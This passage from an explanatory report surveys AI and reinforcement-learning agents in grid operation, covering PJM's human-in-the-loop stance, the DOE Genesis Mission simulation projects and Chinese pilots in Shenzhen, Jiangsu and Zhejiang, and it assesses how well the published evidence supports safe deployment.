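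The obstacles lie mostly outside the learning algorithms. In its comparison of suppliers, NESO found poorly developed control-room screens and no integration with the systems companies use to monitor and operate their grids. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization*, which draws on interviews with experts from European grid companies, attributes slow adoption to heavy computation and to research that leaves out practical limits. A better agent would run into the same problems. For example, an operator can't use a plan that relies on a switch nobody can operate remotely.

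### American plans

PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, held a summit on AI in October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports that PJM's chief strategy officer ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and said that operators' judgement matters more than ever. The suggested uses of AI include planning outages, forecasting and training operators. PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool it developed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from companies that want to connect power plants to the grid. HyperQ checks, for example, whether an applicant has shown that it controls the land. A mistake in this review may delay a project but can't overload a power line.

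The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in research, is also mainly about analysis. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to simulate the effects of connecting new consumers to the grid. The project aims to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours. A single conventional processor taking 10 milliseconds per scenario would need 116 days.

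Other Genesis teams are working on related tools. Medeiros Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, describes faster analysis of storms that disable several components at once. The article also describes plans to build on a language model for grid operators. Arizona State University leads work on a planning tool, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). The programme's targets are to speed up decisions by a factor of 20 to 100 and improve cost and reliability by up to 10%.

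Fast learned simulators could eventually let a grid agent check far more possible failures before it acts. Engineers would first have to measure how often the simulator labels a dangerous case safe. They would need to use conventional software to recalculate a random sample of the cases labeled safe, because rechecking only those labeled dangerous would not reveal these errors.

### Agents that act on Chinese grids

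Chinese companies have reported more direct control. China Daily (2025) describes a system in Shenzhen that detects faults on a 110-kilovolt network, works out how to restore power and switches to a backup supply. In a simulated fault, it restored power in 17 seconds. The local power company calls this a 95% improvement over manual work, which implies nearly six minutes by hand. One successful test doesn't show how the system would handle faults where restoring power is dangerous, such as when a repair crew is working on the line.

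State Grid's work in Jiangsu used reinforcement learning to control voltage and reduce energy losses. The company installed a prototype in a control centre, where it exchanged data with the grid management system every five minutes. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that trained agents produced effective actions in under 20 milliseconds. This result comes from numerical studies using snapshots of the real grid, so the evidence is closer to a shadow-mode test than to a record of live control. The agents also trained periodically on new data.

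The clearest case of a reinforcement learning agent acting on a live grid is a State Grid pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang province. On 12 June 2026, high solar output caused power to flow backwards through the local network. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent sent stop commands to hydropower units and changed the operation of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

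The company says the area's solar forecasts are now 97.2% accurate and that its rate of renewable energy use has risen by about 32% in a year. Forecast accuracy does not measure how good the agent's decisions are, and weather, new equipment or higher demand could account for part of the rise. Running the grid with and without the agent in alternate weeks would give a fairer comparison. State Grid plans to expand the system within the province, but to justify the expansion on safety grounds, it would need to publish how often the agent's commands were blocked, overridden or followed by an overload.
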